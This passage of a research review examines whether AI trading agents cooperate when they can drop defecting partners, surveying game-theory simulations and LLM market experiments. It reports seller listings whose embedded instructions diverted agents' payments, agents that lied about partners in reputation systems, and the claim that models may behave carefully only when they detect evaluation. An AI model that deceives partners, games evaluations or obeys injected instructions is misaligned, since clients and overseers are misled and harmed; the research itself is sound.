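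If pairs always stay together or always split up, a partner's future behavior no longer depends on what the agent does, and the population learns to defect regardless of its variance. In other models, fixed pairs can sustain cooperation only because agents can retaliate.

### What these simulations leave untested

The agents in *Defection at First Sight* are tabular, meaning they store a separate number for each action in each situation. They can't use a partner's explanation, notice that two tasks are similar, or distinguish a failed payment from fraud. They also can't plan a fraud that their few categories of situation don't cover, such as cooperating for five rounds and cheating on the sixth. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how agents with these abilities would behave.

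Neural networks, which can generalize from one situation to another, allow more complicated strategies. Anastassacos and colleagues already used small ones. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), each agent has separate networks for playing the game and for choosing an opponent. But in both designs agents choose partners using information about others, which is easier than dealing with strangers.

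Training also took far more experience than agents could gather in a real market. Each agent played five million episodes of 20 rounds, or 100 million rounds, which would take over 11,000 years if each round were a one-hour job. Developers would have to train such agents in simulation, and the agents would then meet partners from other developers, whose payoffs and habits might differ from those in training. Every agent in these studies learned alongside the same population from the beginning. None of the experiments tested a trained population against a newcomer built to defect and then leave, which would show more directly whether the threat of leaving works.

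The slow start may be less of a problem for agents built on language models, which are trained on much human writing about trust and cheating before they make their first deal.

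## Do language-model agents cooperate more when they can avoid defectors?

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text, and developers steer it with written instructions called a prompt. Training leaves different models with such different habits that an exit option could greatly change one agent's behavior and have no effect on another's.

### How models treat partners they can't choose

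Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. No model could choose or leave its partner. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this from the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated least and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 most:

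| Model | Cooperation overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to playing Tit for Tat, and GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22.2% of the time) than after its partner had cooperated (14.3%).

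The overall rates aren't strictly comparable. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played both each other and scripted opponents. The nine most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only scripted opponents, once for each combination of game and opponent. Different opponents may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between 92.8% and 2.1% after a cooperative move.

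Cooperation also changed sharply from one generation of models to the next. It fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have released newer models since, so these rates are probably out of date. Such instability is a problem for partner choice because a client's experience with a supplier may predict little about how the supplier will behave once it runs on a new model.

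### Which agents would mind losing a partner?

Avoiding defectors can raise cooperation through assortment, meaning that cooperators interact more with each other, even if no agent changes its behavior. It can also deter cheating, but only among agents that cooperate more when they might lose a partner for cheating. Other agents could protect themselves by avoiding GPT-5 Nano, but there is no evidence in its record that being avoided would make it cooperate more.

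Behavior in the last round hints at which models the threat might influence. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

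Gemini 3 Pro looks like the worse partner, but its cooperation seems to depend on whether it expects to interact with the same partner again, so the threat of losing that partner can give it a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning could lead it to defect and then leave when new partners are easy to find.

A more direct test compares lasting partnerships with constantly changing ones. Gao and Raffo (2026) made this comparison with five small open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, using human figures from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. In that experiment, people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed.

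Most of the models cooperated about as often with changing partners as with a fixed one. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and the largest fall, Gemma's, was from 93% to 88%. Phi-mini's cooperation rose from 28% to 50% when partners changed. The threat of exit is unnecessary for an agent that cooperates just as readily with someone it will never meet again, and it wouldn't change the behavior of one that defects whether or not they will meet again.

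This is weak evidence about the agents that companies now deploy. The models were old and small, and each seems to have played only one game of 100 rounds per version. The opponent also had a memory in one version but not the other, so the versions differed in more than the partner. The prompt told the models that they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy.

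More capable models do respond to whether they keep the same partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The models scored 0.59 when they kept the same partner and no more than 0.32 when partners changed every round, even though they could see each new partner's record. In single-round games, all but the oldest model defected almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that defected, although it cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's longer games. This casts some doubt on the idea that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, at least when it is told to maximize its own points, as it was here.

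Leaving could also help agents that rarely defect unprovoked. Suppose two agents cooperate in the first round and then choose only according to the rates in the table for Claude Opus 4.6. Each occasionally defects even after its partner has cooperated, the partner nearly always retaliates, and cooperation is slow to resume. The cooperation rate falls to about 59% by the tenth round and 38% in the long run. If the agents instead separated after any defection and each immediately found a similar partner, they would cooperate about 94% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from games with scripted opponents and the calculation leaves out agents that would exploit the chance to start over with a new partner.

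### Dropping partners with a bad reputation

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) present RepuNet, a system in which agents rate each other and decide whom to keep as a possible partner. After meeting another agent, an agent writes a short description of it and scores it from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to form or keep a link to that agent, and it can drop a link without the other's consent.

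The agent can also gossip about its partner to a third agent of its choice. The listener judges how credible the story is, partly from the gossiper's reputation, then revises its opinion of the partner and may drop its link to them. Favorable gossip can't create a link to a stranger, because two agents have to meet first.

Twenty agents used this system in three scenarios. The first was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join an electricity-saving scheme that inconvenienced each of them but helped the community. In the third, a trustee proposed how to share the proceeds of an investment, the investor's money doubled, and the trustee then kept or broke the deal. The success rates below are averages over the last five rounds of each of five runs, all with GPT-4o Mini.

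| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The gain was similar with other models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the runs Ren and colleagues illustrate, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, and agents with bad reputations ended up with few links.

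None of the four versions isolates the effect of partner choice. Even agents with neither reputation nor gossip formed links, though they had no ratings to guide them. The table therefore shows how much ratings add when agents can form links. To measure how much the freedom to drop partners adds, the experimenters would have to keep the ratings, gossip and prompts but assign partners at random, regardless of the links agents wanted. If cooperation stayed at 93%, avoiding defectors would have contributed nothing.

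The prompts could also account for part of the gain. They instruct agents to judge partners by their trustworthiness and willingness to help, and to assess their own reputation by the same standards. These reminders might make a model more cooperative even if no partner ever stopped working with it.

The prompts also complicate the result, because they described ten of the agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. Without the system, the overall cooperation rate was 9%, so the altruists can't have cooperated more than 18% of the time. With it, the rate was 93%, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, even if the altruists always did. (The 18% and 86% figures assume that every agent made equally many choices.) The system therefore changed how self-interested agents behaved, but it may have needed altruists to get cooperation started. A run without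 any altruists would show whether it did.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip and conclude that the agents prefer to share good news. They may be right, but 85% of agents were joining the scheme by the end, so there was mostly good conduct to report. Knowing how often agents told others about a defection they had just suffered would be more informative.

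If victims do tend to keep quiet, a cheat loses one partner at a time, much as in exit without information. This hardly mattered with 20 agents, where removing gossip caused a drop of only two to four percentage points, because the agents could learn about each other directly. In a market of thousands, agents would seldom have met their next partner before, so silence about cheats would do more harm.

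### Refusing to help known defectors

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used prompts that describe every agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. In the main game, a donor can give up 1 unit to give a recipient 5. Nine agents meet in random pairs, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can't reward or punish its donor later.

In the ALIGN system, the recipient posts a public message about the donor after each meeting. It chooses one of five tones (praise, neutral, mockery, complaint or criticism) and writes the text itself. Later donors can read all these messages before they decide whether to help. They can refuse to help a partner but can't refuse to be paired with it.

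A donor who helps gives up c now and, if others reward it, receives b the next time it is a recipient. If a payoff one turn later is worth γ times as much as a payoff today, helping can be worthwhile when γb ≥ c. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be at least 0.2, and the prompts set it at 0.99. Without gossip, helping brings nothing in return. If everyone knows which round is the last, helping isn't worthwhile in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one.

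The table shows the share of donors that helped. In the open-ended games, the agents expected play to continue indefinitely, but it stopped after 36 meetings. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as reasoning models, which are suited to working through a problem before answering, and the others as chat models.

| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
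|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

The reasoning models helped almost only when a good reputation could benefit them. When Zhu and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, where helping is no longer in an agent's interest, DeepSeek's thinking version stopped helping and o4-mini helped only 1% of the time, though Kimi-K2 still helped about half the time. Enforcement by partner choice requires agents to respond to what they stand to lose, and most of these agents seem to do so.

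GPT-4o Mini still helped every time at γ = 0.1. Most of the RepuNet results come from this model, so they may reflect its readiness to go along with talk of reputation more than the effect of incentives.

The comparison with and without gossip isolates the effect of information better than RepuNet does, but imperfectly, because agents in the gossip version also read a notice that messages about them are permanent and may affect how others treat them. Zhu and colleagues could separate the notice's effect from that of the messages by giving agents the notice without showing them any messages. Isolating partner choice would require keeping the messages and letting some agents decline a match and receive another, while the rest could only withhold help.

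Cooperation dropped sharply when recipients could gossip only by posting a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a score, a full message can explain why an agent refused to help.

Zhu and colleagues also added a silent agent that always defected. The others criticized it and helped it less the more often it had defected. In a harder test, two agents always defected, falsely praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two defectors, since they could compare public messages with their own experience.

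Agents that were not attackers also sent false messages. One Qwen3 agent received a donation but reported it as a defection and advised others not to help the donor. This kind of error could shut out an honest agent. A Gemini agent thanked a donor that had given it nothing.

A simulated market with six sellers and six buyers comes closer to partner choice, because buyers may refuse to buy. Sellers can offer high or low quality. Buyers can order a cheaper standard product or a customized one, which is worth having only if the quality is high. Among agents running DeepSeek's thinking version, gossip raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% and the share of customized orders from 8% to 95%. Agents running GPT-4o Mini earned about the same overall with gossip as without it.

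But the option to refuse can't explain these gains. A buyer gets 0 by refusing and 1 from a standard product even if its quality is low, so it has no reason to refuse. Buyers could punish a bad seller by switching to the standard product, which leaves the seller with 1 instead of the 3 it would get by filling a customized order with low-quality goods. It's also unclear whether buyers could choose their seller. Zhu and colleagues say that buyers select a seller, but their prompts assign one to each buyer.

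### Other ways to get agents to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues compare four alternatives to partner choice. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price.

In the repetition version, the same partners meet again with probability 0.8 and can see the last three rounds. In the reputation versions, partners change every round, and each player sees its partner's recent record and, depending on the version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the mediation version, players can delegate their decision to a third party that follows a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. In the contract version, players can agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

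The second column below gives the average score when all six models are equally common. The third gives the score after a simulated process in which models that earn more become more common. This process doesn't make sense for the reputation versions.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
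| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation did best in the equal mix, but both rely on something outside the relationship, either to make the payments under a contract or to make the moves under mediation. As with escrow, contract payments can depend only on conduct that an outsider can check. Repetition doesn't require outside help, and it did nearly as well once the weaker models had become rare.

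The poor result for reputation in Tewolde and colleagues' study is hard to reconcile with ALIGN, where some models almost always cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models, while all the regular agents in an ALIGN run used the same one, which probably makes it easier for them to settle on the same rule. ALIGN's agents also read judgments in plain language instead of lists of moves, and its prompts gave the future more weight. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

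The models also used the records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They also cooperated less when the record was longer or another round was more likely, although a good reputation should be more valuable when more rounds are expected.

Partner choice might increase cooperation, because players in these versions had to play with known defectors. A player that defected to protect itself then got a bad record too, which is the same weakness that image scoring has. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative players could spoil everyone's interactions in this way. If honest agents could turn down known defectors, their records would stay clean. *CoopEval* doesn't test this because it assigns all partners, but it could add a reputation version with the same records in which players may decline a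 partner.

### How to test partner choice alone

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, gave language-model agents an exit option. Six agents played a tournament of prisoner's dilemmas, and after any round either player could end the match and go on to the next opponent. Each agent had too few rounds to play every match to its full length, so leaving a bad partner saved rounds for a better one. All three versions of the tournament allowed exit and differed in whether agents played for themselves, for a team or for both, so comparing them shows the effect of team competition but not of exit.

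A clean test would need at least four versions of the same game, with the same model and neutral names for the moves:

| | No records of past behavior | Records of past behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners can't leave** | Retaliation only | Retaliation and reputation |
| **Partners can leave** | Exit without information | Exit with reputation |

Comparing the two rows would give the effect of exit alone in the first column, and its effect when agents already have reputations in the second. The prompts should contain no personalities or advice about trust, and should differ only in the sentences that explain leaving and records. A further version should separate pairs at random, as often as they separate when agents can leave. This would show whether any gain comes from choosing when to leave or from the turnover of partners.

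Higher cooperation in the group wouldn't show whether the option to leave had deterred defection or had only kept cooperators together. To test this, experimenters could pair each agent with two scripted partners in separate runs. One cooperates until the agent defects and then leaves, while the other keeps cooperating whatever the agent does. An agent that cooperates more with the first partner is responding to the threat of losing it.

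Finally, the test should include a scripted agent that plays defect-and-run. Language models that cooperate from the first round out of habit would be easy for it to exploit. They would have to become wary of strangers, as the Q-learning agents did, and no experiment has yet shown whether they would do so before the scripted agent had done much damage.

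## Do AI agents choose trading partners on the right grounds?

Partner choice rewards careful work only if clients can tell who does it and choose those sellers. Agent A has to find sellers who could check its table, compare them, judge the returned table, work out whose fault any error is, and switch sellers if it is B's. A mistake at any of these steps can leave A with the wrong seller.

The last three steps determine how risky cheating is for B. Suppose A notices a skipped check half the time, blames B in half of those cases, and leaves in half of the cases where it blames B. B then loses A after one skipped check in eight. In the running example, that is too rare to deter cheating, however long B would have to wait for a new partner.

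### Finding and comparing sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with language-model agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 assistant agents ordered meals for their customers from 300 restaurants. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music, and an order was worthless unless it included all of them. The assistants searched a directory, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received priced proposals, and paid for one. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

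When the directory returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Ordinary keyword search was harder, especially with longer lists. Going from three search results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but models that contacted more restaurants didn't get better results. For these agents, a larger pool of sellers worsened the client's outside option, when it should have improved it.

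The assistants rarely compared offers. They took the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but in the mildest case the assistants took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of only 4.5. These ratios measure how seldom the assistants waited, but not how much their customers lost, because a customer loses nothing when the assistant takes the first of several equally good offers.

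When offers do differ, this habit affects what sellers invest in. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 a job and put 1 of it back into the business. The careful seller spends it all on checking, and its work is worth 3 to a client. The fast seller spends half on checking and half on replying sooner, and its work is worth 2. Clients pay 1, so they gain 2 from the careful seller and 1 from the fast one, which makes both offers acceptable. The fast seller replies first 90 times in 100. The results for 100 jobs are as follows:

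| What happens | Careful seller earns | Fast seller earns | Clients gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients take the first acceptable offer | 20 | 180 | 110 |
| The careful seller copies the fast one | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clients wait for both offers but can't tell them apart | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Clients wait and recognize careful work | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The careful seller earns five times as much by copying its rival, but this leaves its clients worse off. Spending on a polished description would have the same effect if clients chose the most polished offer. Clients who wait for both offers recover less than half of what they lose, unless they can also recognize careful work.

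Later tests with newer models have examined the effect of list order rather than reply speed. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models make 3,600 hotel bookings each. Five small models almost always took the first option. The other 23 chose based on what the hotels offered, and more capable models did so more consistently, but they valued features differently. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more a night for one extra point of guest rating, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, would pay about $500 more. How much a seller gains from good work therefore depends on which model is choosing.

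In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked agents to choose between two software tools. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini picked the first tool more often than the second by about 72 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the second. Nano's bias disappeared when one tool plainly didn't cover the region or language needed. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, also reports a strong bias toward options listed early. The agents in Kireyev's and Wang's tests saw every option at once, so it remains open whether newer models would wait for a slower but better offer.

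### Choosing by description

Bansal and colleagues also tested restaurant descriptions that contained fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about rivals or direct instructions to the agent. The direct instructions often diverted all payments by GPT-4o and two of the open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics.

Newer models are not reliably better at choosing on the right grounds. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), claims such as a prestigious affiliation reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro's selections by up to 32.5%. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that appeals to authority or popularity got agents to choose an invented brand over an established one with identical specifications 50% to 73% of the time. Open sales pressure, such as a warning that stocks were low, worked 10% to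 13% of the time.

Praise can also lead agents to hire a seller that can't do the job. In Wang's experiments, some tools had a numerical limit too low for the task, such as 5 MB when the file was 300 MB. Nano picked such tools 16% of the time when the listings contained no praise and 51% when they did. When the listings showed limits as separate fields and left out the sales text, the rate was 12%. That is only slightly better than ordinary prose without praise, so this format helped mainly by removing the praise.

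A description of a partner's personality can decide who gets the work. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) ran 375 trials in July 2026 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one of six partners for a task. They told it that all six had the same model, capability, tools, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. In the 150 trials where the chooser had no assigned personality, it picked the conscientious partner 103 times, the open-minded one 33 times and the anxious but vigilant one 14 times. It never picked the extraverted, agreeable or balanced partner. It chose the open-minded partner for every creative task and the conscientious one for most of the others.

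Choosers that had a personality picked a partner with a similar personality 11% of the time, below the 17% expected by chance. Whether agents favor their own model family is a separate question. The agreeable partner got no work in any of the 375 trials, although agreeableness is associated with better performance in human teams.

These choices weren't necessarily mistakes. The experiment tested one model and measured which partners it picked, not how well the work turned out. The description of the conscientious partner included the words "reliably finishes what it starts", which would be a good reason to hire anyone if it were true. But a dishonest agent can make the same claim, because making it takes no effort, unlike working for free.

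### Losses that nobody notices

Clients may also not realize they got a poor deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

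This was one of four parallel markets, and the deals in the other three were only simulated. In two markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. It sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

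Participants didn't notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

People leave when they believe they could do better elsewhere, whether or not they are right, so a loss they don't notice doesn't make them leave. Unless the bicycle's owner knows about the $65, they have no reason to be unhappy with $38, replace the agent or avoid the buyer, so neither the agent nor the buyer is penalized. Likewise, the fast seller's clients gain 1 per job and may never find out that they could have gained 2.

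Anthropic did not test cheating, however. The market was short, and its participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet to hand over the goods. Agreeing to a low price is also different from being cheated. Participants overlooked a difference of about a fifth of the median price, but they would surely have noticed if an item they had bought never arrived.

### Blaming the right party

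If A does find an error in its table, B may not be responsible. A may have sent faulty records or given vague instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. B may also have passed the job to a third agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that misunderstandings can spread quickly along such chains if each agent carries out requests without questioning them.

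Suppose half of all sellers are careful and deliver a bad table one time in ten, while the rest are careless and do so half the time. After one bad table, A can be 83% sure that its seller is careless. If A's own records also spoil three jobs in ten, and A can't tell the two causes apart, the figure falls to 64%. If A leaves after one bad table, it will often drop a careful seller, but if it waits for more evidence, it gives careless sellers more work.

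It also matters whether the supplier meant to cheat, since one that cheats deliberately is likely to do it again. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), a preliminary analysis of agents' reasoning classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of suppliers'. A customer that treats every failed delivery as fraud would therefore often be wrong.

### Moving to another seller

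Agents usually respond when cheating is obvious. In the same contracting study, they retaliated against a partner who defected immediately in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. But some were slow to respond. Claude Opus 5, as a supplier, lost 19.6 units before it stopped dealing with such a partner.

Agents do worse when they have to infer quality from indirect evidence. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated supermarket with five possible suppliers for each product. Agents could see suppliers' prices but could judge quality only from returns and reviews. GPT-5.5 looked at all the critical evidence before 97% of its orders and price changes. Even so, customers returned 6.5% of what it sold, compared with 2.0% for a fixed policy that had access to the simulator's internal data. That access makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the researchers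 also found that agents gave too much weight to price and too little to quality.

Agents may also stop comparing partners too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Choi, Li and colleagues had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5 7B often settled on one peer within a few rounds and kept it, even when it was the worse one. This made little difference, because the worse peer would get only five fewer answers right on average in 50 rounds.

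When one peer succeeded 60% of the time and the other 40%, Qwen still ended up relying on the worse one in half the runs. Giving Qwen a formula for balancing trying out peers against relying on past results reduced this to 23%. When a separate program did the calculation and showed Qwen the scores, Qwen never ended up relying on the worse peer. Developers may therefore be able to fix this particular weakness easily.

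*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes a simulated market in which customers stayed even though they would have been better off leaving. Four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each customer had either a big or a small problem and didn't know which. A cheap treatment cured only small problems, and an expensive one cured both. The expert decided which treatment to give and which price to charge.

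Experts instructed to maximize their own earnings almost always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Customers avoided them at first, but came back once prices fell. When customers could recognize individual experts, they earned $55 in total, less than the $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Switching between experts would not have helped much, since nearly every expert cheated. When customers couldn't recognize experts, they earned $160.

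But when the experts had no stated objective, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184, so the experiment doesn't show that recognizing a partner is harmful in general. In both cases, customers focused mainly on the price and gave little thought to what the experts stood to gain by cheating.

### Defects that appear late or never

Slow detection alone can make the threat of exit useless. In the running example with δ = 0.8, if clients discover a skipped check at once, a wait of 0.71 rounds to replace a lost client is enough to keep a seller honest. If discovery takes one round longer, the seller can cheat twice before the client leaves, and the necessary wait rises to about two rounds. The necessary wait is 4.6 rounds with a delay of two rounds and about 13 with a delay of three. With a delay of four or more, no wait is long enough to keep the seller honest.

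A can look for hidden defects by testing B with records that contain known errors. A has to prepare and pay for these extra jobs, and B must not be able to recognize them as tests. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that language models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior, so a dishonest seller might work carefully only in tests.

Sampling real work avoids that problem. If a careless seller leaves errors in 5% of records and A rechecks 20 at random, A finds at least one error 64% of the time. A wait of about 1.2 rounds is then enough to deter cheating. If only 1% of records contain errors, A finds one just 18% of the time with the same sample size, and the wait must be 11 rounds. Rechecking 300 records would raise the chance to about 95%, but in a table of 3,000 that means redoing a tenth of the work. Sampling is therefore better at catching widespread carelessness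 than rare but serious faults.

If A can't judge the work at all, it can pay a third party to check it. A check that costs 2 would use up A's entire gain from a job. If twenty clients of the same seller share one check per round, each pays 0.1, but they all depend on the same report. The checker's work may be as hard to judge as B's, and B has a reason to bribe the checker. Tomašev and colleagues note that hard-to-verify work, such as open-ended research, requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. They add that for critical tasks, the cost of monitoring an AI agent may make a human the cheaper choice.

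In Erlei and Meub's market, when experts were liable for curing whatever problem a customer had, every customer took part, even in one-off dealings, and none went untreated. But liability requires an authority to enforce it, and partner choice is supposed to work without one. A milder rule, which let customers see which treatment they had received and prevented experts from charging for the other one, didn't reliably help. When customers could recognize experts and the experts had no stated objective, the rule reduced the market's total income from $322 to $242. Customers still didn't use the prices to work out which treatment an expert would profit from giving.

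## What stops a cheat from returning under a new name?

If A catches B skipping a check and warns every other client, the warning covers only B's name. B's operator can open a new account, which clients have no reason to avoid.

In the earlier example with twenty clients who share what they know, B earned 40 by working honestly and only 3 by cheating. If new names are free, B can cheat each client under a different name and earn 60. A charge of 1.10 per name would make honest work more profitable again, since the cheat would keep 38 and an honest agent with a single name would keep 38.90.

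Returning under a new name to escape a bad record is called whitewashing. A cheat can also run many identities at once and hide that they have one owner. These are called Sybil identities, and cheats often use them to post fake reviews.

Returning under a new name and faking clients are both easier for software than for people. A plumber who changes his name still has the same face and lives in the same town. An AI agent's skill lies in its model, code and instructions, which its operator can copy to a new account. The copy works as well as the original but doesn't carry its record. The operator can also run hundreds of copies, with some selling work and others posing as satisfied clients.

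### Why newcomers pay dues

Known cheats will return under new names if a community treats newcomers better than it treats them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem for a large population whose members meet at random and can change their identities. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members.

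Suppose agents in good standing cooperate with each other, but a newcomer has to do its first job for worthless credits. It loses 1 in that round and earns 2 in each later one. An established agent that cheats gains an extra 1 today, but then has to start again under a new name and gets −1 next round instead of 2, a loss of 3. If it has an 80% chance of still being in the market next round, its expected loss is 2.4, so it does better to stay honest. The first job resembles the trust-building phase, except that an agent goes through it once per name rather than once per partner.

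Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one when players have finite lives and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because without them, a community might trust every newcomer on the understanding that one defection by any of them would end the trust for all. In a large population with occasional errors, that trust wouldn't last long.

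The dues deter cheats from starting again, so the losses fall on honest newcomers. In the example, a newcomer gets 3 less than it would with fair treatment. Its established partner gets 1 of that, and the other 2 are lost. An agent that works for 100 rounds loses 1.5% of its earnings, but one created for a five-round project loses 30%.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, lists identifier commitments and payments for identifiers as remedies. If agents pay a fee for a name, the community can treat newcomers well from the start. In the example, the fee would have to be at least 1.25, the cost of the useless gift discussed earlier, but agents would pay it only once per name. A fee still keeps out honest agents that expect to earn less than the fee.

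### When a good name is worth cashing in

A good reputation gives an agent something to lose, but it also brings in business that the agent can steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects. Reputation in the model has a level (how good the reviews are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), each from 0 to 1. In the simulations, the amount of business is the square root of their product. A seller with 0.9 on both handles 0.9 units of business, while one with the same level but a maturity of 0.04 handles 0.19.

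In each period the agent can work honestly, earn a fee and spend something on quality, which improves its later reviews. Or it can take what clients have entrusted to it and start again from a penalised state, usually a new name with almost no reputation. Let x be the amount of business, f the fee per unit, θ the share that the agent can steal, K the cost of re-entry, and β the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Honesty pays at least as well when

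f·x − cost of quality + β·(value of the old name) ≥ θ·x − K + β·(value of the new name),

where the value of a name is everything the agent can expect to earn with it from the next period on.

The comparison is easiest when reviews change a reputation so slowly that it stays practically fixed. Spending on quality then brings nothing, and an honest agent's fees are worth f·x / (1 − β) in total. The baseline values that Gatta and colleagues use are f = 0.06, θ = 0.7 and K = 0.05, and a new name attracts 0.01 units of business. An agent that steals once and then works honestly under its new name compares with an honest one as follows:

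| Business (x) | Honest, β = 0.95 | Steals, β = 0.95 | Honest, β = 0.9 | Steals, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

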